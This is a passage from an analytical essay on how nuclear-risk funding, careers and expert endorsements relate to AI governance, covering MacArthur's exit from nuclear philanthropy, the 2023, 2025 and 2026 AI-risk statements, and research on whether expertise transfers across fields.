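Aldred listed several possible benefits. A fellow would practise research and find out whether it suited them, learn about geopolitics and how governments coordinate, and have a finished piece of work to show an employer. An unnamed source in Washington also said that it was relatively easy to reach the forefront of nuclear risk work, which would give a young researcher standing to talk to policymakers about other catastrophes. But Aldred admitted that neither the knowledge nor the contacts would be the best ones for AI. To partly make up for this, the fellowship let nuclear fellows join a seminar on AI governance.

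In making this argument, Aldred assumed that the applicant couldn't get a summer place in AI governance and would otherwise do an unrelated internship while reading about AI in the evenings. Research on nuclear winter would probably be better preparation than that, but that is a weak alternative. In a footnote, Aldred accepted Aird's point that other training grounds might be better.

In a reply under the post, Aird agreed that nuclear projects could build career capital and that they would be the best next step for some people. But he thought there were many more direct routes into AI governance, some of them very open to beginners. He advised applying for roles in both fields, because people are bad at judging their own chances and applications are often quick. This is better advice than the original argument, because applicants find out from employers whether they would be accepted instead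 of guessing.

Since early 2022, AI companies, government institutes and think tanks have created many policy jobs, while the nuclear field has become harder to enter. Manning (2026), who wrote *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* while on a fellowship at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that organisations working on disarmament and non-proliferation are generally not hiring much. Many have only one or two staff under 27. A student who took Aldred's advice today might spend a year looking for a nuclear job to prepare for an AI job that was easier to get.

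A survey of AI policy staff's previous jobs would help settle how many came from the nuclear field, but nobody seems to have published one in 2025 or 2026. Without one, the claim that the nuclear field is a training ground for AI policy rests on plausible reasoning and a few well-known people.

### MacArthur's exit

Foundations influence careers by paying salaries, choosing which subjects to fund, hiring people away from the organisations they support, and withdrawing from a field. The largest recent withdrawal from nuclear work was by the MacArthur Foundation, which had supported the field for about four decades.

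In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation started a "Big Bet" programme on nuclear weapons. The time-limited programme aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate existing stockpiles by 2025. The foundation spent just over $100 million between 2015 and 2020, then asked consultants to review the results. They found no "clear line of sight" from the grants to the programme's larger goals in the time available.

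Staff at the foundation mostly blamed politics. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote in *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions* that grantees had produced credible policy ideas that reached senior people in Congress and the White House. But the first Trump administration had left the Iran nuclear deal and the INF Treaty, and the three didn't expect the new president, Joe Biden, to make up the lost ground by 2025.

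The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It emailed its grantees in February 2021, and Politico brought the news to a wider public in July.

This explanation puzzled the people who lost the funding. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asks why the foundation didn't choose a different nuclear goal if it couldn't reach the one it had chosen. Ruhl, commenting online as christian.r, wrote that the consultants had assessed the work on weapons material and had warned against treating their findings as a verdict on the whole field. Ruhl's understanding was that internal politics and changing priorities, not poor results, had ultimately driven the withdrawal.

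The timing fits the idea that a change in leadership led MacArthur to stop funding nuclear work. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* dates the arrival of a new president, John Palfrey, to 2019. In 2020 Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, left to run the Ploughshares Fund. But these dates don't prove why the board decided to leave the field. The reason also matters for research, because an exit that had little to do with the grantees' performance would make a better natural experiment.

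The MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field slowly, committing about $30 million to a last round of grants, which it called a capstone. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that, apart from the money for anchor organisations, $5.5 million went to bringing new people into the field, $4.3 million to rethinking nuclear deterrence and $3.1 million to the security problems of expanding nuclear power. The foundation chose the final recipients in June 2022. It made its last payments at the end of 2023, according to its *Remaining Hopeful Amid Global Security Challenges* (2024).

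The sums were large for small organisations. The Arms Control Association received $400,000 a year towards a budget of $1.6 million. If it had cut staff in proportion, it would have lost about three of its 11.5 full-time posts. In *‘A big blow’*, Tierney (2021) told supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that it was losing $335,000 from a budget of around $1.2 million. Both organisations were asking for donations at the time. But by early 2024, Tierney told Inside Philanthropy that the Center was "very stable" and would adjust. The big institutions had more protection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative spent more than it received in 2022, but it had net assets of about $79 million.

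### How large the gap was

The prediction of lost staff comes from Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*. Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, and had access to its data on grants. Private donors were giving about $47 million a year to nuclear work, and around $15 million of that came from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and is close to effective altruism, was expected to give about $10 million a year. So the shortfall after 2023 would be:

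gap = 15 − 10 = $5 million a year

Toma thought this figure understated the damage, since MacArthur's money was flexible and lasted several years. She had "very high confidence" that its withdrawal would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". However, the same report lists whether experts will move to different fields as an open question. The two statements are compatible, because people can leave nuclear work by retiring or taking a job in a bank, so she could be confident that they would leave without being confident that they would move into AI or biology.

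Toma's report received support from a fund run by Founders Pledge, which had made its own estimate before commissioning the work. Founders Pledge put the shortfall at over $7 million, also after allowing for Longview. The difference between $5 million and $7 million soon mattered very little, because Longview's money didn't arrive. The FTX Future Fund was to have supplied most of it, and FTX collapsed in November 2022. Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give away in 2023. At that rate the gap after MacArthur's last payments would have been:

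gap = 15 − 0.5 = $14.5 million a year

Without MacArthur's money, about $32 million of the original $47 million would have remained if every other donor had given as much as before. Some estimates put MacArthur's share of the field's private money as high as 45 per cent, which would make the loss larger.

Later writers have added to the confusion. In 2026, Gross put current philanthropic funding at $40–50 million a year, with roughly 30 per cent coming from MacArthur, and said the total would fall further because of the foundation's exit. But MacArthur had by then made no nuclear payments for two years. The range looks like the total from before the exit, and subtracting MacArthur's share leaves roughly $28–35 million.

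Organisations had few other sources of funding. Open Nuclear Network notes that many had already tried to replace foundation money with government grants, which then shrank as well. Open Philanthropy, which might have filled the gap by itself, chose to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity. Young analysts interested in catastrophic risk could see that those two fields were hiring.

### The new funders

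Longview hired Carl Robichaud from the Carnegie Corporation, an older foundation where he had managed nuclear grants, to lead its nuclear programme with a colleague. He had long known the grantees, while Longview's donor network had previously given mostly to other causes. He stayed in the same field, but his move between funders may have brought more nuclear expertise into effective altruism than any report did. His knowledge of the field could not, however, make up for the later loss of FTX money.

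Longview and Founders Pledge both belong to the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, the $10.2 million funding pool of 2025. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025), Carnegie would provide up to $4 million of this over two years. If the whole pool is spent over two years, it comes to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of the money might have gone to nuclear work even without the consortium, because Carnegie and Longview were already funding the field.

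Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the funders received nearly 500 applications for the first round and funded 12 of them, roughly one in 40, with a total of $5.44 million. Longview contributed to ten of the twelve projects. Founders Pledge contributed to only one, giving $40,000 of the $440,000 for a set of back-channel talks by the mediation charity Inter Mediate.

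The Consortium has said that it wants to fund the next generation of experts and to explore the effects of AI. The titles of its first twelve awards give little sign that its members are using the money to draw nuclear specialists towards AI. None mentions AI, and only one, from Perry World House, mentions emerging technologies. Three projects, worth about $1.36 million together, concern nuclear danger in outer space. The others deal with crises, deterrence, the effects of nuclear war and China's arsenal, which are familiar subjects for nuclear analysts.

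Founders Pledge's own fund, by contrast, gave about $1.68 million to ten projects in 2025. About $690,000 went to mainly nuclear work, including the research that Ruhl had inspired and a new dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts. About $890,000 went to AI work, some of it combined with biosecurity. Several recipients are security organisations with wide interests, such as the Institute for Security and Technology, which got $140,000 to plan American–Chinese talks on very advanced AI. Staff at these organisations can move from nuclear weapons to AI without changing employers.

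Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy, which trains arms control professionals, to add advanced AI to its curriculum. The grant also supported a research group and a 2026 conference in Reykjavik for mid-career specialists. Founders Pledge says that most arms control experts are largely unaware of how fast AI is improving. Teaching them about AI is cheaper than training AI researchers in diplomacy from scratch, and they can keep their nuclear jobs.

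Donors gave Founders Pledge's fund $8.25 million in 2025, and about $7.5 million was still available in early December. Founders Pledge expects to spend most of that in 2026, and those grants will be a better guide than the first ten to whether nuclear work keeps its share.

### Whether the experts went elsewhere

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented nuclear experts leaving for other risk fields, though Toma's forecast might lead one to expect such moves. There is some evidence that people have left nuclear policy and better evidence that fewer are entering it, but hardly any about where those who left have gone.

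The evaluation of MacArthur's last grants drew on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Some of the newcomers whom MacArthur paid to bring in during its final years may therefore have left when it did. The evaluators don't say how many left or what they did next. The interviews ended only seven months after the last payments, and nearly half of the anchor organisations had found some replacement money, which may have postponed redundancies.

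Manning says it has been difficult to keep young staff since the pandemic, but mainly blames isolation and burnout. Manning acknowledges that the evidence is one person's experience and conversations with colleagues. Gross believes that career options in nuclear policy have narrowed as money has shifted to pandemics, AI and the climate. He gives no count of departures, and fewer openings for beginners would also shrink the field, even if no established expert left.

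In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed between 300 and 400 NNSA workers and almost immediately tried to get them back (Fortune, 2025). The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* describes how government and the nuclear industry are also losing specialists to retirement. These people design warheads, guard sites or run power stations. Few of them would ever have depended on a MacArthur grant, so their departure is not evidence about the effect of MacArthur's exit.

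Even a careful count of resignations could miss some of the shift from nuclear work to AI. Gross recalls that after the Cold War some arms control scholars kept their funding by presenting their expertise as work on non-proliferation. He urges today's specialists to make similar connections with AI safety and other fields. An analyst who takes that advice may spend half the week on AI while keeping the same job and title, and would still appear on staff lists as a nuclear expert.

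## Endorsements across fields

A nuclear specialist can support an AI proposal without changing jobs or learning anything about AI. Signing a public statement takes a few minutes, and the organisers can use the specialist's name for years.

### How a name changes a reader's mind

Most people who read a warning about AI cannot check it, so they judge whether the person giving it is competent and honest. In 1951 the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment on this kind of judgement. They gave students articles on several subjects and changed only the name of the source. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, named as its source either Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all the subjects, a net 23 per cent of students moved towards the article's view when the source was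 respected, against about 7 per cent when it was suspect. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students no longer connected the argument with its source.

An endorsement crosses fields when readers trust someone on one subject because of what he did in another. For example, readers might trust Mike Mullen on AI because of his career in the navy, whether or not he deserves that trust. Oppenheimer, by contrast, knew a great deal about atomic energy, so the students had good reason to listen to him on that subject.

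In principle, a signature should affect a reader only to the extent that the person was likelier to sign a true claim than a false one:

odds after = odds before × P(signs if true) / P(signs if false)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI has a 20 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4). An AI specialist then signs it, and the reader thinks the specialist would have signed with a probability of 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The signature is three times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise to 3 to 4 and the probability to about 43 per cent. An admiral who can't judge the claim might have signed with a probability of 0.3 in both cases. That ratio is 1, so his signature shouldn't change the reader's estimate. But a reader who admires the admiral's naval career may use a ratio of 3 anyway.

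Long lists of signatures are also easy to overrate because the signatories may not have reached their views independently. If ten specialists, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, had studied the question separately, their signatures together would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If nine of them had relied on the tenth, the list would be little stronger evidence than one signature. Most nuclear specialists who sign statements about AI are presumably relying on AI researchers. Their signatures are still some evidence that people used to alarming claims found this one credible, but much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

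Signatures can also have an effect without changing anyone's opinion. One stated aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures take severe risks from AI seriously. People who had worried in private could then say so without looking eccentric.

### Three statements

| | May 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
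| Organiser | Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit | Future of Life Institute | A physicians' anti-nuclear group and an assembly of Nobel laureates, with the Vatican as host |
| Form | One sentence | One sentence | Preamble and six principles |
| Main demand | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, enable a slowdown in AI, abolish nuclear weapons |
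| Names the organisers stressed | AI scientists and company heads | Public figures from left and right | Nobel laureates |

The 2023 statement places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It includes no call for laws or limits, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without changing their plans. Over 300 people had signed it at launch, according to Fortune (2023).

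The comparison with nuclear war was central to the publicity. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline and quoted Oppenheimer. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. He also pointed to successful international cooperation against nuclear war. These references alone only draw on the nuclear field's public image, but when a former disarmament official signs the statement, a member of that field is choosing to back the comparison.

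The October 2025 statement has a narrower subject and makes a much stronger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't mention nuclear weapons or pandemics, so any credibility it takes from those fields comes entirely from its signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) sets out the Future of Life Institute's launch material, which included a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans agreed that superintelligence shouldn't be developed until there is scientific agreement on its safety.

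More than 1,000 people had signed the statement when Fortune (2025) reported on it. The total later reached almost 65,000, and the Future of Life Institute more recently counted 134,015. A total that large reflects the statement's popularity rather than its signatories' expertise. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, confirmed its 2023 signatories by email or personal contact.

Nuclear organisations led the effort behind the Rome Declaration of 2026. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) credits the idea for the assembly to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a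 nuclear weapon. It proposes a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and calls for negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed time. It also opposes fully automated self-improvement by AI systems unless people can monitor and halt them, and asks governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

This declaration also uses concern about AI to support the older cause of nuclear abolition. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the physicians' board, argued that nuclear weapons had to be abolished because the integration of AI into nuclear systems could not be reversed. Someone who came to Castel Gandolfo worried about AI left having backed abolition, so the nuclear field gained an endorsement from the AI field.

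It isn't clear how many people signed the Rome declaration. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) mentions over a dozen Nobel laureates. Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026) reports more than 200 signatories, which is roughly the number of participants.

### Specialists and famous names

A small minority of the signatories on the 2023 list were specialists in the older risks. Angela Kane had been the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Allison Macfarlane had chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Andrew Weber, who helped remove uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994, later ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Carl Robichaud signed while managing Longview's nuclear grants. The biologists included Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who has long warned about engineered pathogens, and Stephen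 Luby, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases. Andrew Snyder-Beattie ran biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, so his signature is weaker evidence of what outsiders thought.

The same list includes the musician Grimes, the actor Ramy Youssef and the podcaster Sam Harris. Nearly everyone on it is labelled either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", so Kane and Grimes share a category. The "AI Scientists" include a director of marketing science at Meta. Job titles can also leave out relevant experience. The Center for AI Safety described Des Browne only as a member of the House of Lords, although he had been Britain's defence secretary and was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Martin Hellman is listed as an emeritus professor of electrical engineering. He is famous for cryptography, but he has also spent decades writing about the risk that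 nuclear deterrence will fail.

Mullen and Susan Rice, the best-known security figures on the 2025 statement, are harder to classify. Mullen advised two presidents on all military matters, including nuclear ones, and publicly supported the New START treaty. Rice was President Obama's national security adviser during the Iran nuclear talks and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Both had to make decisions with the help of specialists but were not specialists themselves. Two other supporters had much closer ties to nuclear policy. Jon Wolfsthal handled arms control and non-proliferation on Obama's National Security Council, and commented that a technology as capable and lethal as humanity "must not be unleashed" until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. Beatrice Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. The launch material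 lists her simply as a Nobel laureate, without saying what the prize was for.

Prince Harry, Meghan, Stephen Fry, will.i.am and the businessman Richard Branson brought fame. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two prominent figures on the American right, probably reassured people who would have ignored a list headed by Obama's former adviser.

The organisers in Rome openly divided the work between laureates and experts. For their earlier assembly in Chicago, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the laureates as "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience" and placed them beside experts on the subject. Andrea Ciucci, a Vatican official, called the Rome Declaration particularly important because Nobel laureates had signed it (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*). The signatories include Juan Manuel Santos, who won the peace prize for ending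 a civil war in Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a doctor who treats survivors of sexual violence (The Elders, 2026, *Humanity at the Threshold*). Both are admirable, but neither has a particular claim to expertise on warheads or AI.

The specialists attended but attracted less publicity. Pugwash's delegation included Tariq Rauf, who used to work on verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Tatsujiro Suzuki, a former vice-chair of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. It also included Götz Neuneck, a German physicist and arms-control researcher who had signed the 2023 statement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sent AI experts, according to the Arms Control Association.

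### Agreeing with part of it

A signature doesn't show how the signer interpreted the statement. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the 2023 statement. Two days after its publication, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same group as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". That comparison gave the sentence its force, but it also persuaded at least one person to sign a claim he rejected. Schneier concluded that he should stop signing group statements.

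The 2025 statement left less room for misunderstanding, but its supporters still described it differently. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the text calls for a prohibition. Published copies of the Rome Declaration also differ in wording. The Bulletin's copy includes a call for nuclear states to "strengthen strategic stability", a phrase from deterrence theory that The Elders' copy omits.

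Specialists who write their own articles can say exactly how far they agree. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford expert on cyber and nuclear policy, did this in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), published in the Bulletin on 2 October 2026. They accept that AI is a nuclear danger, but base their case on systems that already exist. They begin with a warning about self-improving superintelligence from an AI researcher resigning from Anthropic, then set superintelligence aside because it is poorly defined and hasn't arrived.

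Slovic and Lin's argument starts with psychic numbing, a weakness in human judgement in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. In an experiment they describe, researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Each person saw only one of two possible strikes. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to fighting on, compared with 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million. When the researchers later showed both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, as the smaller strike started to look moderate.

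These people had accurate casualty figures, so better information alone would not have fixed their judgement. AI could worsen the problem by sending leaders more reports and warnings than they can absorb. For example, a system might correctly report that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official might mistake this for preparation to attack. Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their worst impulses.

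The experiment involved no AI, so the part about AI rests on argument alone. The two of them argue carefully and stay close to what they know. A campaigner could fairly cite them in support of keeping AI away from launch decisions. Citing them in support of a ban on superintelligence would misuse their names, because the article doesn't depend on that technology ever existing.

Other specialists reject even the limited claim. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Slovic and Lin also expect a human to make the fatal decision. They differ over how much to blame the AI for putting that person under pressure.

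Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, supports the Rome appeal, but nearly all the measures he proposes are nuclear policy. He wants a binding commitment to human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from escalating, and independent audits of military AI. He relies on the AI developers' July appeal for the claim that AI may soon develop beyond human understanding, so a reader who trusts him on that point is trusting the developers.

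### Experiments on endorsement and advocacy

*Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested the effect of learning about the endorsement. In the summer of 2021, he randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to see either a summary of it or a message about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. They also requested its articles on vaccine efficacy substantially less often, which is stronger evidence of distrust than a rating because they were turning down useful information. The endorsement barely changed participants' views of Biden or Trump.

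In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin note that the journal's presidential endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and, by considerably less, their trust in scientists in general. Among Biden supporters, the gains in trust were small and mostly not statistically significant. However, a presidential election is much more partisan than AI risk, which most people don't yet associate with one party.

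Scientists seem to lose less credibility when they argue for policies close to their own subject. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) reports an experiment from the summer of 2014, which a co-author described in The Conversation. More than 1,200 American adults read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. Five did no detectable harm to Wilson's credibility or that of his colleagues. The exception was a post recommending more nuclear power stations. One of the other five posts urged limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, so policy advice alone can't explain the loss. Readers may have thought that nuclear power was outside his expertise, or they may have disliked nuclear power itself.

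"No detectable harm" has to be read with the sample in mind. Six groups of about 200 people would reliably reveal only fairly large differences. With the usual standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest would be about:

difference = 2.8 × √(2 / 200) = 0.28 standard deviations

A smaller loss of credibility could easily have gone unnoticed, and it would matter to someone who signs a statement every few months. Climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned colleagues not to treat them as permission to say whatever they like without thinking about the repercussions.

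*Endorsements vs. information* reports an experiment from October 2020 that compared Covid-19 vaccine endorsements from a specialist and a famous politician. About two-thirds of Americans in the control group said they would take a vaccine once one was available. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, raised this share by 5.5 percentage points, with no difference between Republicans and Democrats. The standard error on this effect is 2.4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. An endorsement from Donald Trump lowered the share by more than 9 points on average and widened the gap between the parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's fully offset the drop from Trump's.

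Fauci was speaking about his own subject, so his 5.5 points may be closer to the most a nuclear expert could achieve on AI than to a typical result. Trump's result shows that a famous name can drive away more people than it attracts. The Future of Life Institute's pairing of Bannon with Rice therefore looks sensible, although nobody seems to have tested whether the effects of such a pairing cancel out.

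A field's reputation also affects how much credibility its members can lend to a cause outside it. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries most people trust scientists and want them to engage more in policymaking. But *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), which had 7,800 participants, found that liberals in the United States generally trust scientists more than conservatives do, and that the size of the gap depends on the kind of scientist. If a biologist and a nuclear physicist sign the same statement about AI, the same readers may therefore trust one more than the other.

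Experiments on AI warnings have mostly varied what the warning says rather than who gives it. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their much greater concern about present harms. These results suggest that warnings can change opinion, but they don't show whether the same warning would change it more if an admiral or a virologist endorsed it. As of December 2026 no published experiment appears to have made that comparison, so the size of the effect for the three statements is a guess.

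### Officials are a different audience

The participants in these experiments were ordinary adults, who usually answered within minutes of reading the material. The organisers of the three statements mainly hoped to influence governments, and a signature could matter more or less to officials than to survey respondents.

Officials with specialist staff can ask for a briefing, so they have less reason to rely on a stranger's reputation, although few ministries in 2023 had anyone who could assess a claim about extinction from AI. Officials may also know the signatories. Kissinger had eaten lunch in the same building as Meselson, and a general who served under Mullen knows his judgement far better than a survey respondent who reads his title. That knowledge could make Mullen's signature more or less persuasive to the general.

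Officials also need political cover, which endorsements can provide. A minister who already worries about AI may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, then act once retired commanders have voiced the same worry in public. A survey of that minister's beliefs would find no change, even though the endorsement changed what the minister did. Equally, an official can be persuaded in private and do nothing because the budget is fixed or the party is opposed. An average shift of 5 points among thousands of voters is a real result but a poor guide to policy, which may depend on whether one adviser read the list of endorsers carefully.

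Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the 2023 statement within days. He acknowledged that people would be concerned by reports of existential risks "like pandemics or nuclear wars", so the comparison had reached a head of government. But he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. All three men signed the statement, and Sunak might have said much the same if they had been the only signatories.

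## Whether expertise in one catastrophe carries over to another

Anyone who relies on an admiral's or a virologist's opinion of AI is guessing that some of that person's knowledge applies to it. In a 2019 article in the journal *Mind*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave reasons to distrust such guesses. He called the fault of judging questions outside one's expertise "epistemic trespassing".

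One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and then the Peace Prize for campaigning against nuclear tests. Pauling later insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Two controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit, and Pauling disputed them.

### Ballantyne's argument

Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An outsider lacks one or both. Outsiders who realise this have a reason to doubt their own answer, and should become less confident unless they have good grounds for dismissing that doubt. Many outsiders to machine learning won't realise it, because noticing how little they understand takes some knowledge of the field.

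Ballantyne considers three ways an outsider can answer the doubt. The outsider can argue that the other field has no evidence or skills relevant to the question, that the answer doesn't depend on anything the outsider lacks, or that skills from the outsider's own field also work in the new one. He accepts that each defence can succeed, but he thinks people use them too readily. A retired general who says that military judgement applies to AI is using the third defence, and would need some evidence that this judgement does carry over.

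In 2018, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposed that scientists who speak outside their field, where an audience could take them for experts, should say that they are doing so. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement only partly met this standard, by sorting its signatories under two broad labels.

### Questions that no field owns

An obvious reply is that the most important questions about catastrophe don't belong to a single field. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on what future models can do, how lethal a pathogen can be, and how governments would respond. A computer scientist who estimates the probability of extinction is therefore trespassing too, in biology and politics.

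Ballantyne anticipated this reply. He calls such questions hybridised and thinks they make trespassing more common. The dispute over what killed the dinosaurs shows how a hybridised question can be answered well. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, who had worked on the atomic bomb, his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists proposed that an asteroid impact was the cause. Many palaeontologists resented the intrusion. But the team had found a layer of iridium, an element rare in the earth's crust, by making rock samples radioactive and measuring the radiation. Palaeontologists had no such method, though they knew far more about fossils than Alvarez did. Each side was competent on part of the question, but this doesn't mean that everyone's opinion on the whole question was equally good.

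So it helps to divide a nuclear specialist's expertise into parts, and to look for evidence on each.

### Facts, governments and negotiation

Technical facts are the part of expertise that carries over least. Knowing how plutonium behaves doesn't help anyone understand a neural network. Even the habits of mind that come with technical mastery seem tied to their subject. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people chess positions for a few seconds. Masters remembered positions from real games far better than beginners did, but lost nearly all of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Technical knowledge does carry over when a question belongs to both fields. The NNSA's list of warning signs, for example, was useful to Anthropic because the company's question was still about nuclear weapons.

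Knowledge of how governments make decisions seems to carry over much more easily. Some of the same ministries and advisers handle both subjects, and a former official knows that a legal department may block a treaty text. It is less clear whether this knowledge helps anyone predict what a government will do. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades and published the results in 2005. Specialists did rather badly in their own subjects and about as badly outside them. But an AI institute may want a former official for knowledge that Tetlock didn't test, such as which office has to approve a proposal. That knowledge presumably carries over when the same office is in charge, but it is less useful when a company makes the decision.

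Some experimental evidence suggests that negotiating skill transfers, but it comes from classrooms. Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner (1999) gave management students two cases that used the same bargaining technique. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the technique in a new negotiation as students who read them separately. In related work by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, about 30 per cent of students applied the lesson of a military story to a medical problem unprompted, and about 75 per cent did so after a hint that the story was relevant. People can apply a method to a new subject, but they often need someone to point out where it fits, so an arms negotiator working on AI would probably need a colleague who knows the models.

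Real negotiations are compatible with this. Wendy Sherman, who led the American team in the nuclear talks with Iran, had trained as a social worker, and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, handled much of the technical bargaining in 2015. Nobody seems to have tested whether arms negotiators would do better on an AI agreement than people who have spent their careers on trade or fisheries.

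### Judging events that have never happened

The remaining part is the ability to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Nuclear specialists have thought about this for longer than anyone, but history gives them little to work with. If something hasn't happened in n years, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest yearly risk that is still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence:

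highest yearly risk ≈ 3 / n

By 2022, 77 years had passed since Hiroshima without a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of years without an event, puts the upper limit on the annual risk at 3.9 per cent. A risk that high would add up to a chance of about 95 per cent by 2100. The record therefore rules out very little, and any narrower estimate depends on judgement.

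The Forecasting Research Institute studied that judgement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on the various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier short-term forecasting. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined a team from the other group for another round. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

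The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent, while the superforecasters' medians were 9 per cent and 1 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction included a fall in population to below 5,000.

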